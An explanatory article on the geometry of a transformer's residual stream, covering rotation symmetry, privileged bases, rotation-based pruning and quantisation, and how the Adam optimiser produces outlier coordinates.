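# Coordinates, Directions and Regions: What Can Be Interpreted in a Transformer's Residual Stream

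## How a transformer represents a token as a vector

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It represents each token as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers that each layer of the network updates in turn. Interpretability researchers study these vectors to understand what happens inside the network. They can often learn much more from a whole vector, certain weighted sums of its numbers, or a group of similar vectors than from a single number, which is usually hard to interpret.

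### One token's path through a small model

GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards, but larger models still follow its general plan. It has 12 layers and represents every token as a vector of 768 numbers. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes it concisely. This section follows the last token, "is", in the text "The capital of France is", the position from which the model has to predict "Paris".

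The model first looks "is" up in its embedding matrix, a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. This vector is the token embedding, and it consists of the same 768 numbers wherever "is" turns up. GPT-2 then adds a second vector that depends only on the position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token position. (Many newer models bring position in through the attention blocks instead, so their stream starts as the token embedding alone.)

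Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block, short for multilayer perceptron. Each block computes a vector of 768 numbers and adds it to the stream. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), lightly adapted, the stream *h* after layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

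GPT-2 Small therefore makes 24 additions in all, and no block ever replaces the stream outright.

Attention blocks move information between positions. Each block in GPT-2 Small has 12 heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the stream at the current position and at every earlier one by a matrix, which gives a vector of 64 numbers per position. It takes a weighted average of these vectors, and another matrix turns the average back into 768 numbers. To set the weights, the head multiplies the stream by two more matrices to get a "query" vector for the current position and a "key" vector for each position in the average. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. For example, a head at "is" might put most of its weight on "France" and copy information about France to "is".

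The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long (3,072 numbers here), applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as reading from and writing to the stream. Both operations are linear. A block reads weighted sums of the 768 numbers, and what it writes can spread over all 768. The stream does no processing itself, and what one block adds stays there for every later block unless one of them adds the negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this, which frees up space in the stream.

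There is one complication. Before a block reads the stream, the model normalises a copy of it. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation: subtract the mean of the 768 numbers, divide by their standard deviation, then apply a learned weight and offset to each. Many newer models use RMS normalisation, which skips the mean and divides every number by the root mean square of them all,

$$\text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}$$

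where *d* is the width of the stream, before it applies learned scales. Division of this kind gives every vector the same length, so a block receives information about which way the stream points and none about how long it is. The rest of layer normalisation is a fixed linear step plus a constant, and one can fold it into the neighbouring matrices, so the linear picture mostly survives.

After layer 12 the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix, which has one vector of 768 numbers per vocabulary token. The score for "Paris", its logit, comes from multiplying the final stream and the "Paris" vector entry by entry and adding up. A function called softmax turns all the scores into probabilities. Since the final stream is a sum, each score is a sum as well. Leaving the last normalisation aside, one can write it as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build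 Predictions* (2023) does:

$$\text{logit}_w = \Big(x^0 + \sum_l a^l + \sum_l m^l\Big)\cdot u_w$$

Here *x*⁰ is the starting vector, *aˡ* and *mˡ* are the attention and MLP outputs at layer *l*, and *u_w* is the unembedding vector of token *w*. Multiplying out the bracket splits the score for "Paris" into a sum of terms, one from the starting vector and one from each block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the general version of this decomposition. In the starting vector's term, the token embedding can only reflect which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

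Little of this has changed since GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the two gpt-oss models have a stream of 2,880 numbers per token, RMS normalisation before every block, and 24 or 36 layers. Their vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, so the embedding matrix holds about 579 million numbers. Each MLP block has many versions, called "experts", and the model uses four of them for each token, but their outputs still go into one stream. The 18 open models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) have streams of between 2,880 and 8,192 numbers per token.

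*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is an exception. It widens the stream from one vector per token to several parallel ones, with learned mixing between them. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't transfer directly to such models. Findings about coordinates and directions in ordinary transformers may need to be established again for these models.

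### Points, directions and regions

A list of 768 numbers fixes a position in a 768-dimensional space, just as three numbers fix a position in a room. Three dimensions are enough to explain the terminology, so suppose a model's residual stream is only three numbers wide and holds the vector (1, 2, 2) at some token.

The whole vector is a point at a distance of √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 from the origin. Each entry is a coordinate, also called an axis or a dimension. The second coordinate of this point is 2.

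A direction is a vector of length one, for example (0.6, 0.8, 0). A point's value along a direction is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the point (1, 2, 2), this is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 2.2. Blocks and the unembedding read from the stream with weighted sums of this form, which is one reason to look for meaning in directions.

A subspace consists of all the combinations of a few directions. The combinations of (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1) form a plane through the origin. Our point has the values 2.2 and 2 along these directions, plus a remainder of 0.4 along (−0.8, 0.6, 0), which is perpendicular to the plane. An attention head in GPT-2 Small passes on 64 numbers, so everything it writes lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions within the 768-dimensional residual stream. Two heads can write to subspaces that share no direction.

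A region is a neighbourhood of nearby points. Say that three similar tokens have the points (1, 2, 2), (1.2, 1.8, 2) and (0.8, 2.2, 2). Their centre is (1, 2, 2), and they vary in one way only: the first coordinate rises as the second falls. A description of a region needs both the centre and the variation. Location matters here in a way that it doesn't for directions, since (10, 20, 20) points the same way as (1, 2, 2) but is nowhere near it. (A block that reads an RMS-normalised copy could not tell those two apart, so distance from the origin is a less useful clue than it looks.)

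A coordinate is itself a direction. The second coordinate, for example, is the value along (0, 1, 0), a weighted sum with one weight set to one and the rest to zero. It is therefore clearer to ask whether the 768 directions along which the computer stores the stream are more meaningful than another set of 768 perpendicular directions than to ask whether coordinates or directions carry the meaning. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing the stored axes with randomly rotated ones. In theory, there should be no difference, because one can rotate the stream and adjust the matrices around it without changing what the model computes. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) finds that trained models depart from this expectation.

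### Word vectors and the origin of the idea

Researchers were looking for meaning in directions before the transformer existed. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues trained simple networks to predict words from their neighbours, which produced one vector per word, and then added and subtracted these vectors. In a famous example, which they credit to earlier work, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is closest to "queen". *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) adds that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closest to "Paris". Transformers came later and used residual connections, in which each layer adds to a running vector. This idea has roots in LSTMs, highway networks and residual networks for images. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues based their account of how transformers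 compute on that running vector. They preferred the term "residual stream" to the then common "embedding", partly because the vector at one token often comes to hold information about other tokens.

If the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", then a single direction tracks gender across many words, and that direction need not be one of the stored axes. To test such analogies, Mikolov and colleagues wrote 8,869 questions about meaning (capitals, currencies, family terms) and 10,675 about grammar (plurals, tenses, comparatives). For "big is to biggest as small is to what?" they computed "biggest" minus "big" plus "small" and took the word whose vector made the smallest angle with the result. Using vectors from their Skip-gram method, they answered 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions correctly, compared with 9% and 36% using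 vectors from an older recurrent network trained on the same data.

Only the exact word counted as correct, so a synonym was an error. But the search left out the three words in the question, which made the scoring more lenient, because a sum that landed right next to "small" could still be marked correct. Results also vary a lot with the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, another set of word vectors, reached a reported 75% on analogy questions but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark. Vector arithmetic is decent evidence that some relations correspond to directions in some embeddings, but weak evidence for anything more general.

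### Why MLP neurons are a different case

Inside the MLP block, the stored axes do have a special role. The simplest common nonlinear function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The result depends on the axes because ReLU acts on each number separately. Matrix multiplication doesn't depend on the axes in this way, because a suitably rotated matrix gives the same output for the rotated input. GPT-2's nonlinearity is smoother than ReLU, but it also acts on each number separately.

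*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls axes that the architecture singles out like this a privileged basis. According to the 2021 framework paper, MLP activations and attention patterns have a privileged basis, while the residual stream, queries, keys and values do not. *Toy Models* mostly keeps the word "neuron" for axes in a privileged basis, but others use it more loosely. De Varda and colleagues, for instance, use it for a coordinate of the hidden state, so a headline about neurons in a language model may refer to either kind of axis.

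A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a neuron means, but there may be no simple answer. Elhage and colleagues expected the nonlinearity to align features (properties of the input that the model represents and can use later) with single neurons, but they found most MLP neurons hard to interpret. The exceptions were some neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. One explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. The residual stream should be even more crowded, because the outputs of all earlier MLP blocks have to share it. Halfway through a 50-layer model, those blocks together have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates.

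### Three senses of "interpretable"

People who call a coordinate, a direction or a region interpretable can mean rather different things:

- Someone can read a property of the input from it. The usual tool is a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that researchers train on the model's internal vectors with labelled examples.
- Changing it changes the model's behaviour as predicted. Lee and colleagues cite the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet: when researchers raised the model's value along it, the output turned towards the bridge.
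- It recurs in models that developers trained independently, from different random starting weights or on a different design.

Success in one sense doesn't establish success in the others. A probe may pick up a trace of the text's first word in the stream at "is" even if no later block uses it. An intervention on a direction can work for a reason other than the one the researcher's label suggests, for instance because it disturbs several features at once. An axis can also recur across systems without matching a property that people can name, and de Varda and colleagues treat these as separate questions.

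Single coordinates also look weakest when judged by recurrence, because nothing makes two training runs use coordinate 300 for the same purpose. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) finds that the stored axes of nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open research model, appear to differ, to a first approximation, by a random rotation. A direction in one copy may therefore have a counterpart in another, but finding it requires working out the rotation between them. De Varda and colleagues find slightly better agreement between models along the stored axes than along rotated ones. Both results can hold if training slightly aligns the axes of different models and their orientation is otherwise random.

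## Why the architecture gives no coordinate a special role

If we rotate a transformer's residual stream and adjust the weights to match, the value of coordinate 300 generally changes at every token, but the outputs stay the same. The model's behaviour therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of axes to the other. The proof is mostly matrix algebra, and only normalisation needs some care.

### A rotation in two dimensions

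Suppose the stream has two coordinates and holds the vector (3, 1). A block reads it with the weights (1, 0) and gets the first coordinate, since 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. Rotating the space by 45 degrees turns the vector into (1.41, 2.83). With its old weights, the block would now read 1.41. If the weights are rotated too, they become (0.71, 0.71), and the block still reads 3, because 1.41 × 0.71 + 2.83 × 0.71 = 3, up to rounding.

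Writing to the stream works the same way. Say the block adds (0, 2) to the stream, for a total of (3, 3). In the rotated model it has to add (−1.41, 1.41) instead. The total is then (0, 4.24), which is (3, 3) rotated by 45 degrees, so the next block can read it if its weights are rotated too.

The original block reads a single coordinate, while the rotated one reads an even mixture of both. The two models have exactly the same outputs, so the outputs can't determine whether a block reads one coordinate.

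### The same argument for a whole model

Write the stream at one position as a row *h* of *d* numbers, and let *Q* be an orthogonal matrix of size *d* × *d*. Orthogonal means that *QQᵀ* = *I*, so multiplying by *Q* and then by its transpose changes nothing. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that the following replacements preserve the output of a transformer that uses RMS normalisation without learned scales:

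| Part of the model | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding (token and position) | *W*_E | *W*_E *Q* |
| Matrices that read from the stream | *W*_in | *Qᵀ W*_in |
| Matrices that write to the stream | *W*_out | *W*_out *Q* |
| Biases that a block adds to the stream | *b* | *bQ* |
| Unembedding | *W*_U | *Qᵀ W*_U |

To see why, follow one token through the rotated model.

1. The embedding lookup returns a row of *W*_E *Q*, so the stream starts as *hQ* instead of *h*.
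2. Before a block reads the stream, the model divides a copy of it by its root mean square. Rotation leaves this divisor alone:

$$\text{RMS}(hQ)^2 = \tfrac{1}{d}\,hQQ^{\top}h^{\top} = \tfrac{1}{d}\,hh^{\top} = \text{RMS}(h)^2$$

   If the normalised copy in the original model is *x*, the rotated model therefore has *xQ*.

3. The block computes (*xQ*)(*Qᵀ W*_in) = *x W*_in. Its queries, keys, values and MLP inputs match the original number for number. Attention scores depend only on queries and keys, and the MLP's nonlinear function sees only the MLP inputs, so these match too.
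4. The block's output passes through *W*_out *Q*, so it adds Δ*Q* where the original added Δ. The sum is *hQ* + Δ*Q* = (*h* + Δ)*Q*, which is again the original stream, rotated.
5. After the last layer, the unembedding computes (*xQ*)(*Qᵀ W*_U) = *x W*_U. The logits are the same.

A rotation of 768 dimensions has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 adjustable angles, so GPT-2 Small belongs to a large continuous family of models with different weights and the same outputs. GPT-2 Small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, but the argument so far still holds because the transpose of *W*_E *Q* is the rotated unembedding it requires.

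All the matrices that read from or write to the stream have to change together. *ARO* (2026), which uses the symmetry to design an optimiser, distinguishes this coupling across layers from the symmetries within a single attention head. The rotation changes nothing inside the blocks, including each MLP neuron's activation and each head's attention pattern, so the axes of the MLP neurons keep any special role they had.

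### Learned gains and mean subtraction

Real models add a complication. After dividing by the root mean square, RMS normalisation usually multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and this step does treat coordinates separately. The remedy is to move the gains into the next matrix. If *D* is the diagonal matrix of gains, a block computes *xDW*_in, and one can multiply *D* into *W*_in in advance. With gains (2, 0.5) and reading weights (1, 4), for instance, the new reading weights are (2, 2). What remains is plain RMS normalisation, to which the proof applies. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, write the combined change for the key matrix as

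$$W_k \leftarrow Q^{\top} D\, W_k$$

If a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the final normalization layer's gains are multiplied into the unembedding while the embedding stays unchanged, so the adjusted model has to store two matrices.

If the gains are left in place, far fewer rotations are allowed. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that a rotation must then keep the gain matrix diagonal at every normalisation step. If no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the model, only signed permutations do this, which reorder the coordinates and flip their signs but don't mix them. Sweeney checked five open models and found no two coordinates that shared their gains at every step. The stored axes are therefore special only because they are the only ones, up to order and sign, along which the gains take the form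 of one number per coordinate. This is a property of how the weights are laid out, and moving the gains into the next matrix removes it without changing any output.

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, and that doesn't commute with rotation. The mean of (3, 1) is 2, so subtracting it leaves (1, −1), which the 45-degree rotation turns into (1.41, 0). Rotating first and then subtracting the mean gives (−0.71, 0.71), which has a different length.

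The solution is again to move the step elsewhere. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, multiplication by the matrix

$$M = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\mathbf{1}$$

where **1** is a row of *d* ones. Ashkboos and colleagues apply *M* to the embedding and to every matrix that writes to the stream. (Biases that blocks add to the stream need the same treatment.) Everything that enters the stream then has mean zero, so there is nothing left to subtract, and the standard deviation of a vector with mean zero is just its root mean square. LayerNorm's learned offset contributes a constant to whatever the next matrix computes, so it can join that matrix's bias.

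*Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) describes LayerNorm geometrically as restricting vectors to the part of a sphere that lies in the plane perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1). LayerNorm therefore singles out one direction, but that direction weights all coordinates equally, so it favours none of them.

### Why only rotations

Elhage and colleagues, in their paper on privileged bases, state the argument more loosely. They reason that because every block reads and writes through matrices that can take any values, one could apply any full-rank linear map to the stream, including one that stretches it, and compensate by changing those matrices. This would be true if models didn't normalise the stream.

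Doubling the first coordinate turns (3, 1) into (6, 1). Without normalisation, halving the reading weight from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0) compensates for this, and the result is still 3. With normalisation, the original model divides by the root mean square of (3, 1), which is 2.24, and gets 1.34. The stretched model divides by the root mean square of (6, 1), which is 4.30, and gets 0.70. No fixed change to the weights can correct this for every vector. For (1, 3), the original model gets 0.45 and the stretched model gets 0.39, so the correction needed depends on the vector.

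To work for every vector, a map has to change all lengths by the same factor, so it must be a rotation, possibly combined with a uniform scaling that normalisation cancels. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) orders the parts of a network by how wide a range of maps each allows: any invertible map for linear layers, only orthogonal maps for RMS normalisation, and only reorderings for functions such as GELU that act on each number separately. The paper also notes that the matrix need not be square. One can embed a 768-dimensional stream in 1,000 dimensions and preserve the outputs, so the function the network computes doesn't even determine how many coordinates there are.

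### What survives a rotation

The two-dimensional example mostly explains why the architecture gives no coordinate a special role. The table compares the vectors (3, 1) and (3, 3) before and after the 45-degree rotation.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Length of (3, 1) | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Distance between the two points | 2 | 2 |
| Angle between them | 26.6° | 26.6° |
| Result of the block's reading of (3, 1) | 3 | 3 |
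| First coordinate of (3, 1) | 3 | 1.41 |
| Largest coordinate of (3, 1) | first | second |
| Non-zero coordinates of (3, 3) | two | one |

A rotation also preserves subspaces. A plane stays a plane and keeps the same relation to all the points, though it may tilt relative to the axes. Anything computed from lengths, angles and distances carries over, including the clusters the points form and how well a straight boundary can separate two groups of them. Statements about a particular coordinate, or about how many coordinates are near zero, do not carry over.

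Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, measured this by gradually rotating the layer 12 vectors of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with a stream of 896 numbers. A loss that compares the original and rotated vectors coordinate by coordinate rose to about 700,000, while a loss based on CKA, a similarity score that uses only the inner products between vectors, stayed at zero to machine precision.

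A model's behaviour depends on more than the geometry of the points. Han also damaged a model and then restored its internal vectors until their CKA similarity to the original was about 0.99, but its perplexity was still 100 to 10,000 times worse. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5 equally likely tokens.) The symmetry preserves behaviour because the matrices that read the stream rotate along with it. Two models can have the same arrangement of points but matrices that read it very differently.

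The same applies to anything researchers store separately from the model, such as steering vectors. Sweeney randomly reordered coordinates and flipped signs in the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama, then applied the same changes to steering vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. The effects of steering differed by less than 0.00003 on average, but the ten coordinates with the largest entries in a steering vector had almost no overlap with the original ten. A list of "the most important coordinates for refusal" therefore depends on an arbitrary labeling of the coordinates.

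Such an object can lose its effect if it is not fully transformed. Sweeney moved a small add-on trained for sentiment classification into a reshuffled copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the full transformation, accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 94.5% in the original model. With the right order but the wrong signs, accuracy fell to 52.3%, about the same as without the add-on.

### Rotating a model in order to compress it

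Engineers rely on the symmetry to run models more efficiently. Their methods are good evidence that it holds in real networks, because any error in the argument would directly worsen the models' predictions.

Ashkboos and colleagues designed SliceGPT to reduce the width of the stream. The method runs sample text through the model, collects the vectors at each block, and finds their principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each. It then rotates the stream so that these directions become the coordinates, without changing the model's output. The last coordinates now hold very little, so SliceGPT deletes them together with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices, and only this deletion introduces error.

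SliceGPT uses a separate rotation for each block, rather than one for the whole model, because the vectors at different blocks have different principal components. It adds a matrix to the residual connection to convert from one block's axes to the next's, which requires some extra computation.

Removing a quarter of the dimensions raised the perplexity of Llama-2 70B on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, from 3.32 to 4.60, and that of OPT 66B from 9.33 to 9.68. Llama-2 70B kept 96% of its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks without further training, and it ran on five consumer GPUs instead of seven. Ashkboos and colleagues had first tried deleting the rows or columns with the smallest norms from the original matrices, but removing only a few raised perplexity into the thousands. The two methods also choose what to delete by different criteria, so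 the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rotating the axes. Still, the results suggest that some directions in a trained model are dispensable, and that these don't coincide with stored coordinates identifiable by their small weights.

However, a direction with little variance can still strongly affect the output. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, keep the design of SliceGPT but also estimate how much a change along each direction affects the model's predictions. When they removed 30% of the dimensions of Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity rose from 11.76 to 30.14, compared with 57.17 for SliceGPT. With 20% removed, Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 74.0% for SliceGPT and 85.3% for the intact model. Choosing directions this way reduces the loss in performance, but the loss is still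 substantial at these rates.

QuaRot rotates the residual stream to make its entries easier to round. In 4-bit quantisation, the computer divides a vector by a scale so that its largest entry becomes 7, then rounds every entry to a whole number. If one entry is much larger than the others, the others can round to zero. For example, the scale for (70, 1, 2, −3) is 10, so the vector rounds to (7, 0, 0, 0), which stands for (70, 0, 0, 0).

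A Hadamard matrix is an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. Multiplying the example by a 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix gives (35, 37, 36, 32). Rounding this to 4 bits and rotating back gives roughly (71.4, 2.6, 2.6, −2.6), which is imprecise but preserves some information about every entry. The benefit grows with the width of the stream. With 4,096 numbers, the rotation spreads one large value over all coordinates at 1/64 of its size.

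Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues randomise the signs of a Hadamard matrix and multiply it into the weights, so rotating the stream adds no computation when the model runs. The model still has to perform a few other rotations as it runs, for instance after the MLP's nonlinear function, because one can't move a rotation through a function that acts on each number separately. With weights, activations and stored keys and values all in 4 bits, the perplexity of Llama-2 70B rose from 3.32 to 3.79, and its average accuracy on six tasks fell from 77.1% to 76.0%. The 7B model's perplexity rose from 5.47 to 6.10, compared with 83.12 under SmoothQuant, an earlier 4-bit method without rotation. In 8 bits, the rotated 70B model had a perplexity of 3.33, practically as good as the original. On a consumer GPU, single blocks of the 4-bit 70B model processed prompts up to 3.33 times faster and used up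 to 3.89 times less memory.

Since every rotation preserves the function, one can pick whichever suits the hardware best. Two later methods, SpinQuant and OSTQuant, train the rotation instead of drawing it at random. *DartQuant* (Shao, Chen et al., 2025) reports that this takes a lot of computation and tends to overfit to the training text. Its own method adjusts the rotation only until the activations spread out evenly, without training it on the model's predictions. For a 70B model, this was 47 times faster than the existing methods, needed a tenth of the memory, and took about three hours on one consumer GPU.

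### What the symmetry leaves open

The argument fails if any part of the model can't absorb the rotation. Examples are a ReLU acting directly on the stream, which would break the argument, and coarse rounding. QuaRot's rotation helps only because of rounding, since the rotated model would have no advantage in exact arithmetic.

Freezing the unembedding would also break the rotational symmetry. If developers reuse a fixed unembedding matrix and train only the other weights, a rotation would have to leave every token's unembedding vector unchanged. These vectors normally span the whole space, so only the identity rotation could do that. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports a partial effect of this kind in separately trained models that share input and output weights. Directions that depend on those weights line up across the models, while directions used only between inner layers still differ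 by a rotation. Fixing the axes doesn't give them a meaning, though, since the frozen vector for "Paris" could still be a mixture of all 768 coordinates.

Even where the symmetry is exact, it only shows that the function doesn't determine the axes. Training could still favour some axes over others, just as it favours some weights over others that would work equally well. The evidence on this points in both directions. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained models of the size of GPT-2 Small and used an extra loss term to push the first phase of the network towards a randomly drawn set of axes. The models adopted these axes, and the quality of their output didn't suffer. Training can therefore work with axes that someone else picked at random, at least in small models. (Many of Oskin's runs failed to converge, even without any such intervention, and the averages leave those out.)

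Although the symmetry would allow any rotation, training doesn't move freely among equivalent models. When Sweeney matched the coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B with those of a version trained further on mathematics, 96.2% of them still corresponded to the coordinate with the same number. The further training started from the existing weights and largely kept their axes. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute the special status of the stored axes in trained models to the Adam optimiser.

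## Why training makes a few coordinates unusually large

If training set feature directions independently of the stored axes, each direction would in effect be random. A random unit vector in *d* dimensions has entries of size about 1/√*d*, which is 0.028 for a stream of 1,280 numbers. A feature with a strength of 100 would add or subtract roughly 3 at each coordinate, and no coordinate would be unusually large.

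Tim Dettmers, who works on running language models at low precision, reported that in trained models a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. To explain these results, Elhage and colleagues first asked in their 2023 paper on privileged bases why a large value would fall on a single coordinate, when the architecture works just as well with the value spread over all of them.

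### Counting outliers and measuring kurtosis

Elhage and colleagues trained a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates, then ran it on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They called any value above 6 in absolute size an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates produced at least one outlier, and the number grew from earlier to later layers.

The cut-off of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one token's vector with coordinates *xᵢ* and mean μ, it is

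$$\text{kurtosis}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i}(x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i}(x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

The fourth power in kurtosis gives extreme values most of the weight. Replacing one of 1,280 values from a normal distribution with a value 20 standard deviations from the mean raises the kurtosis from about 3 to about 74.

A randomly oriented representation should have a kurtosis of 3, the value for a normal distribution. The standard way to draw a random direction is to sample each coordinate independently from the same normal distribution and rescale the vector to length one, so its entries look like normal samples. A token's vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, and a sum of independent normal samples is also normal.

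This reasoning only works one way. A kurtosis well above 3 means that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't mean that they aren't. If the strengths of the features were themselves normally distributed, even features that lined up perfectly with the axes would give 3. (Elhage and colleagues think this unlikely, because they expect many features to be absent from most tokens.)

In the 200-million-parameter model, kurtosis was far above 3. Randomly rotating the same vectors reduced it to almost exactly 3. The extreme values therefore came from how the vectors lined up with the stored axes.

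### LayerNorm and rounding

Large coordinates appear even without LayerNorm, an obvious possible cause because its mean subtraction and learned gains depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with RMS normalisation that has a single learned scale for the whole vector, which works identically in any rotated axes. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its coordinates had, if anything, heavier tails.

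Rounding was another possible explanation. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Elhage and colleagues tested this by rotating the trained model, including its weights. If the model relied on its axes for precision, its predictions should have got worse. The loss rose slightly on average, but by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

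That left the possibility that rounding affects the gradients during training. To check, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every block rotated what it read from the stream by the same matrix and rotated its output back before writing, so all the blocks worked in one set of axes while the stream used another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had its own rotation, so no two blocks worked in the same axes.

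Both models learned essentially as well as the baseline, and in both the stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. In the shared-rotation model, though, the outliers reappeared when the vectors were expressed in the blocks' axes. The independent-rotations model had only slightly heavy tails in its own blocks' axes, mainly in early layers.

The outliers therefore follow the axes of the weights, regardless of the stream's own axes, and become large only if the blocks share those weight axes. This is strong evidence against rounding in the stream as the cause. It is also consistent with an effect of Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, which treats each stored weight separately. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam because it was the strongest remaining axis-dependent operation. They hadn't trained a model without it, and they acknowledged that an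 unidentified mechanism might also contribute.

### How Adam depends on the axes

At every training step, the computer works out the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's error changes with each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves all the weights against the gradient, in proportion to it. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, *m* of the gradient and *v* of its square, and changes the weight by

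$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight with a small but steady gradient therefore moves about as far as one with a large steady gradient.

Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 3 and 1. Ignoring the minus sign and the learning rate, SGD steps by (3, 1) and Adam by (1, 1). If we store the same two weights in axes rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again steps by (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. SGD takes the same step whichever axes we use, but Adam's step changes, so it ends up with a different model.

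Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared optimisers directly in *From Attention to Activation*, using GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. They changed only the optimiser, except that they trained the SGD models eight times longer because SGD learns slowly.

| Optimiser | Average kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (keeps only the average of squared gradients) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
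| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam, their own optimiser, multiplies the gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's averages and division in the rotated axes, then rotates the resulting step back. It trains models about as well as Adam but doesn't favour the stored axes. This makes it a better control than SGD, because the SGD models differ from the Adam model in training length, and one of them is also much worse at predicting text.

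The example with two weights shows that Adam's result depends on the axes, but it doesn't explain why a few coordinates grow so large. Kaul and colleagues observed that the largest weights in their models acted on the outlier coordinates, so the optimiser must have made unusually large updates to those weights.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, measured part of this process in Pythia models, whose training checkpoints are public. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a coordinate stays large only if the gradient keeps pushing up the weights that write to it. The raw push, expressed as a growth rate, was around 0.0001, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01. After Adam's division by √*v*, the push on the large coordinates exceeded the decay, while the push on randomly chosen coordinates stayed near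 zero. A tiny but persistent gradient can therefore keep a coordinate large once Adam has rescaled it. The division doesn't explain which large coordinates last, because those that later collapsed had similar values to those that survived.

### Where the optimiser is not enough

The zero-outlier result in the table also depended on two changes to the architecture, one of which was RMS normalisation with a single learned scale. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but gave each coordinate its own gain, as most models do, kurtosis rose from 3.0 to 380.9, higher than the 230.4 for Adam with the same normalisation. One can fold these gains into the next matrix after training, but during training the model learns a separate gain for each stored coordinate, which is another way the choice of axes can affect training.

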